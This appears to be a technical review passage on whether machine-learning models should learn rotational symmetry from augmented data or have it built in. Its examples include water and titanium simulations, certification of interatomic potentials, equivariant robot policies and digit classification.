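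| Random tests passed, with no failures | Highest failing share not ruled out | Chance that a search over 1,000 poses finds a failure at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Showing that a random search has less than a 5% chance of finding a failure takes about 58 failure-free tests for every pose searched. A guided search, like the one Zhao and colleagues used on point clouds, may find one in far fewer tries.

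The 63% figure depends on the failures being spread thinly over every object's poses, as Network A's are. If an exactly invariant model gets an object right, turning the object can't make the model get it wrong, so we learn more from 3,000 clean tests of such a model than from 3,000 clean tests of an augmented one.

Long simulations require far more predictions. Simulating one nanosecond in steps of half a femtosecond takes 2 million force calculations. If 0.1% of them failed, the run would contain about 2,000 bad steps.

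### A water molecule that turns by itself

Rotation symmetry forces the total torque on an isolated molecule to be zero. Let atom i have position rᵢ and force Fᵢ. Turning the whole molecule by a small angle α about an axis n moves each atom by α n × rᵢ, which changes the energy by

−α n · Σᵢ (rᵢ × Fᵢ).

If a molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, the total torque on it is zero about every axis, so its angular momentum stays constant.

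An augmented model leaves a small torque, which a simulation applies at every step. Errors build up over steps much as they do over atoms in a larger system. Random errors partly cancel and constant ones don't, so a constant error a thousand times smaller than the random one adds up to the same total error after a million steps. In a real simulation, the leftover torque changes as the molecule turns, so some of it cancels too.

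Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, measured how learned rotational symmetry affects simulations of water. Their network, the Point Edge Transformer (PET), is exactly invariant to shifts and to the order of the atoms, but learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. They trained it on 1,593 snapshots of liquid water, then compared simulations using the plain network with simulations using its predictions averaged over 36 rotations and reflections.

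| System | Quantity | Effect of the broken symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| One molecule in a vacuum | Angular momentum | Its direction drifts, although nothing acts on the molecule |
| One molecule in a vacuum | Orientation at 300 K | A slight preference for some directions |
| Liquid, 512 molecules | Orientation | Almost none |
| Liquid, 512 molecules | Spacing and relative orientation of molecules | Essentially none |
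| Liquid, 512 molecules | How fast molecules move and turn | None beyond statistical error |
| Ice, nine arrangements of the hydrogen atoms | Relative energies | About 0.02 meV per molecule |
| Ice, nine arrangements of the hydrogen atoms | Positions after relaxation | About 0.001 Å per atom |

Broken symmetry caused problems only for the lone molecule, the input least like the training data, which contained only liquid. The force error from broken symmetry averaged 12 meV/Å for the lone molecule and 1.2 meV/Å in the simulated liquid. For comparison, the network's total force error on test snapshots was 17 meV/Å. As in the vision models, learned invariance got worse away from the training data.

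The ice result bears on the choice of axes. If a prediction varies by at most ε with orientation, then two predictions that differ by more than 2ε come out in the same order whatever the axes. Individual arrangements of ice differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule, but that is still well above twice the typical orientation error. (The rule needs the largest error, though, and 0.02 is a typical one.)

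Averaging over rotations greatly slowed the drift in angular momentum but didn't stop it. Langer and colleagues also randomly rotated the water before every force calculation, which takes almost no extra time. This turns a constant error into noise, which is absorbed by a mild thermostat, the part of the simulation that holds the temperature steady. With these random rotations, the water's structure and motion were indistinguishable from those in the averaged simulation.

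These results cover one network and one substance. Langer and colleagues accept that testing cannot rule out a rare configuration where a model with broken symmetry gives a grossly unphysical answer.

### Crystals that lose their shape

Crystals have more quantities that symmetry sets to zero. Suppose a transformation g maps a crystal onto itself, so that gx = x. An equivariant model then gives

f(x) = f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

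so its prediction has to be something that g leaves unchanged. In the body-centred cubic form of titanium, a half-turn about the x-axis through any atom maps the crystal onto itself and reverses the y and z components of the force on that atom. Those two components are therefore zero. A half-turn about the y-axis does the same for the x component. Similar arguments make the stress equal along all three axes.

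An augmented model predicts these zeros only approximately. The error barely changes benchmark scores, but a relaxation can amplify it. In a relaxation, a program moves the atoms and resizes the crystal's repeating cell to lower the energy until the forces vanish.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, ran this test with a PET model of 730 million parameters. Titanium's cubic form is stable only at high temperature, so it is unstable in a calculation without heat. A slight imbalance in the predicted stress was enough to deform the crystal into something close to a different cubic form. The stable hexagonal form barely changed.

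Averaging over rotations and reflections delayed the collapse without preventing it, because near an unstable point any distortion that isn't exactly zero grows. If a distortion grows by 10% per step, it takes 73 steps to grow from 0.001 Å to 1 Å. Making the initial distortion ten times smaller adds only 24 steps.

The same paper reports how many of 256,963 crystals kept their original symmetry after relaxation. That number depends on how large a distortion the symmetry-detection program tolerates.

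| How the model gets its forces | Symmetry kept, 0.01 Å tolerance | Symmetry kept, 0.1 Å tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| From the slope of its predicted energy | 70% | 88% |
| Directly, as a separate output | 16% | 81% |

Most of the lost symmetry consists of tiny distortions, particularly for directly predicted forces. These distortions can still disrupt automated work, because software that calculates a crystal's vibrations often uses the symmetry it detects to determine what to calculate. Bigi and colleagues point out that overall properties, such as the total distribution of vibration frequencies, hardly change.

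Losing the symmetry can help. An exactly equivariant model would leave the unstable titanium where it was, because every force there is zero, and a careless user might report it as a stable crystal. The broken symmetry moved it towards a better structure. A researcher who wants the cubic form can have the program remove the force and stress components that cubic symmetry forbids, which restores the exact zeros without changing the model.

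### A guarantee for the wrong group

Some models are exactly symmetric under rotations but not under reflections. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) show in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* that this can matter. They tested 64 pretrained models for properties that every correct model must have, so they needed no reference calculations.

One test uses a crystal with two mirror planes and a half-turn. The half-turn forces two shear components of the stress to be zero, but only the mirrors force the third to be zero. Each model gets a score of exp(−d/λ), where d is its deviation from the exact answer and λ sets the strictness, so a perfect model scores 1. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotation and 0.04 on the mirror test. In a simulation whose cell can change shape, a false shear stress slowly pushes the cell's angles away from their correct values. Averaging the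 stress over the crystal and its mirror image removes the error but doubles the computation.

On the rotation test, most models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn it, scored close to 0, although they do well on benchmarks. Even small errors lower the score sharply. Hänseroth and Dreßler give λ = 0.001 for symmetry errors, and at that value a deviation of 0.01 scores about 0.00005. The test also rotates small clusters of atoms, which may be unfamiliar to models trained on crystals. A near-zero score confirms that a model isn't exactly symmetric, which was already known from its design, but it is little evidence of whether the error matters for a given use.

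### Robots and rotated objects

A robot may find an object in any pose, and nobody can demonstrate them all. *Neural Descriptor Fields* (2021) addresses this by describing objects in a way that is equivariant to all 3D rotations and translations. After about five to ten demonstrations of a task, such as hanging a mug on a rack, the robot can repeat it with a new mug in a new pose. The paper claims a guarantee for every position and orientation, and reports tests in simulation and on a real robot. But the guarantee covers only the description of the object, not whether the arm can reach the mug or the camera can see the handle.

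*EquiVLA* (2026) adds symmetry to a much larger system, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It starts from the publicly released GR00T N1.5 and leaves the pretrained image and language network unchanged. It averages image features over eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, and a new equivariant network computes the movements. The complete system is only approximately equivariant, because a 45-degree turn doesn't map the grid of image patches onto itself.

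The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 92.6% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and from 54% to 72% on a real robot over five tasks with 20 trials each. The gain was largest where orientation mattered. The robot stacked a triangular block correctly in 10 of 20 trials instead of 3, while both versions folded shorts in 17 of 20. In CALVIN, where the robot attempts five tasks in a row, the advantage grew from 6 points on the first task to about 16 on the fifth, so more reliable steps do help over a long sequence.

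(The paper also says that symmetry helps most when demonstrations are scarce. Its own figures show the opposite, with a gain of 1.8 points from a tenth of the data and 14.5 from all of it.)

In an appendix, the researchers tested the guarantee more directly. They rotated the objects and the robot's hand by up to 25 degrees in either direction, in 5-degree steps, without moving the camera. The table gives success rates in per cent.

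| Model | 0° | +10° | Average over 11 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.4 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| With the equivariant movement network | 95.2 | 56.6 | 40.3 |
| EquiVLA | 98.0 | 54.4 | 43.7 |

Symmetry more than doubled the success rate at 10 degrees, but all three models did much worse beyond 15 degrees. *EquiVLA* attributes this to the tilted camera and to demonstrations with little variety in orientation. The tilted camera breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, because turning the objects no longer just turns the picture. The limited demonstrations matter because the system isn't exactly equivariant to the tested turns. Every tested angle except zero falls between its eight rotations, and 20 and 25 degrees are nearly halfway between two of them.

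In a separate test, the researchers rotated the top-down picture itself by multiples of 45 degrees, and EquiVLA's equivariance error was 27 times smaller than GR00T's. A low error on the built-in rotations therefore didn't carry over to the turns the robot faced. The extra symmetry also tripled the time per decision, from 64 to 194 milliseconds.

### When the built-in symmetry is wrong

All of this assumes that the task has the symmetry. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* sorts the possibilities by asking what happens to a real input x under a transformation g:

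- The equivariance is correct at x if gx can also occur and the right answer changes as the model assumes. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0.
- It is incorrect if gx can occur but the right answer changes in some other way. A 6 turned upside down is a 9.
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs. Nobody writes an upside-down 4, so the data can't contradict the model's assumption about it.

A single task can contain all three.

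Incorrect equivariance sets a floor on the error, since an invariant classifier can at best give each orbit its most common label. Over all inputs, the floor is

Σ over orbits (probability of the orbit − probability of its most common label).

If all ten digits are equally common and a turned 6 is identical to a 9, then 6s and 9s make up 20% of the digits and a rotation-invariant classifier can get only half of them right, so its error is at least 10%. In an experiment with printed digits, a network invariant to quarter-turns and reflections had an error of 7.5%, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary one. Its error was below 10% because in some fonts a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6. With handwritten digits, reflections caused errors too, since a mirrored 2 looks like a 5. Accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

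When the output is a number, an invariant model's mean squared error can't be lower than the variance of the correct answers over the orbit. Suppose a molecule in an electric field has energy 9 in one pose and 11 in another, and both poses are equally common. The model does best by predicting 10, for a squared error of 1. Giving the model the field's direction as well makes the symmetry correct again, because turning the molecule and the field together doesn't change the energy.

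Extrinsic equivariance sets no such floor, but it can still hurt performance by hiding an easy clue. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirror image of the scene never occurred. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time, while a network equivariant to left–right reflection succeeded 71.5% of the time. The equivariant network couldn't tell the sides apart directly and had to learn which shades belonged where.

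### Testing whether orientation is a clue

An object's usual orientation can help identify it even when rotation doesn't change its label, as with the coffee mugs. Lawrence and colleagues test for this bias by randomly rotating half of a dataset and training a small network to tell the rotated examples from the originals. An accuracy of 50% means the network detected no preferred orientation.

When the data is always upright and the rotations are quarter-turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "rotated" half is still upright and looks the same as the original data. On handwritten digits, the network reached 86.9%. For 3D rotations, it reached 93.9% on ModelNet40 and 98.3% on the small molecules in QM9, so both datasets have strong preferred orientations.

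Such a bias can make an ordinary network look much better than it is. The table shows a transformer's percentage accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Training | Tested on original poses | Tested on random poses |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | 78.1 | 16.9 |
| With random rotations | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Augmentation reduced accuracy by 16 points on objects in their original poses and raised it by 45 points on objects in random poses. The right choice therefore depends on the mix of poses in use. By these figures, augmentation gives higher average accuracy once more than about 26% of objects are in random poses.

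Augmentation doesn't always hurt when the bias is strong. On QM7b, another set of small molecules, the test network reached 89.7%. Yet augmentation almost halved the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, which describes how its electric charge is distributed, even for molecules in their original poses. An equivariant network did even better.

To tell these cases apart, Lawrence and colleagues check whether an object's orientation predicts its label. An untrained equivariant network assigns each object an orientation, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. On ModelNet40, the second network was right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so orientation carried some information about the class. For the properties of QM9 molecules they tested, the advantage was only 2% to 5%. They haven't established a threshold above which symmetry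 does harm.

They also suggest why symmetry can help with molecules that all face the same way. Small groups of atoms recur within molecules at many angles, so a network gains from treating them alike. When the test used fragments of QM9 molecules instead of whole ones, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### When average accuracy is enough

Average accuracy is a reasonable standard if the poses in use resemble those in the test, nobody searches for poses where the model does badly, and small errors stay small. Screening for new materials often meets these conditions. On a benchmark for identifying stable crystals, the PET model of Bigi and colleagues had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed crystals and false alarms) of 0.924, against 0.925 for the best equivariant model listed. They averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations,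 but report that this significantly affected only the relaxed positions of the atoms.

The share of the group that training can cover also matters. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies a model needs to be trained on if its predictions can change noticeably over 0.1 Å. Their estimates are two copies for inversion (reversing every coordinate), about 20,000 for rotations, a million for shifts within a box 10 Å wide, and 30! (about 3 × 10³²) for the orderings of 30 neighbouring atoms. The rotation estimate includes only the directions in which an atom can lie. Including the third angle of a 3D rotation would raise it to about 5 million.

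A dataset with millions of structures, each containing similar groups of atoms at many angles, can cover even that. No dataset can cover all the orderings of the atoms, and modern models of atoms almost always build in symmetry under reordering. Rotational symmetry can reasonably be either learned or built in, and the same model can serve different purposes. Its predictions can be used unchanged for a first ranking of candidates, while a relaxation that has to keep a crystal's symmetry can use them with the forbidden forces removed exactly.
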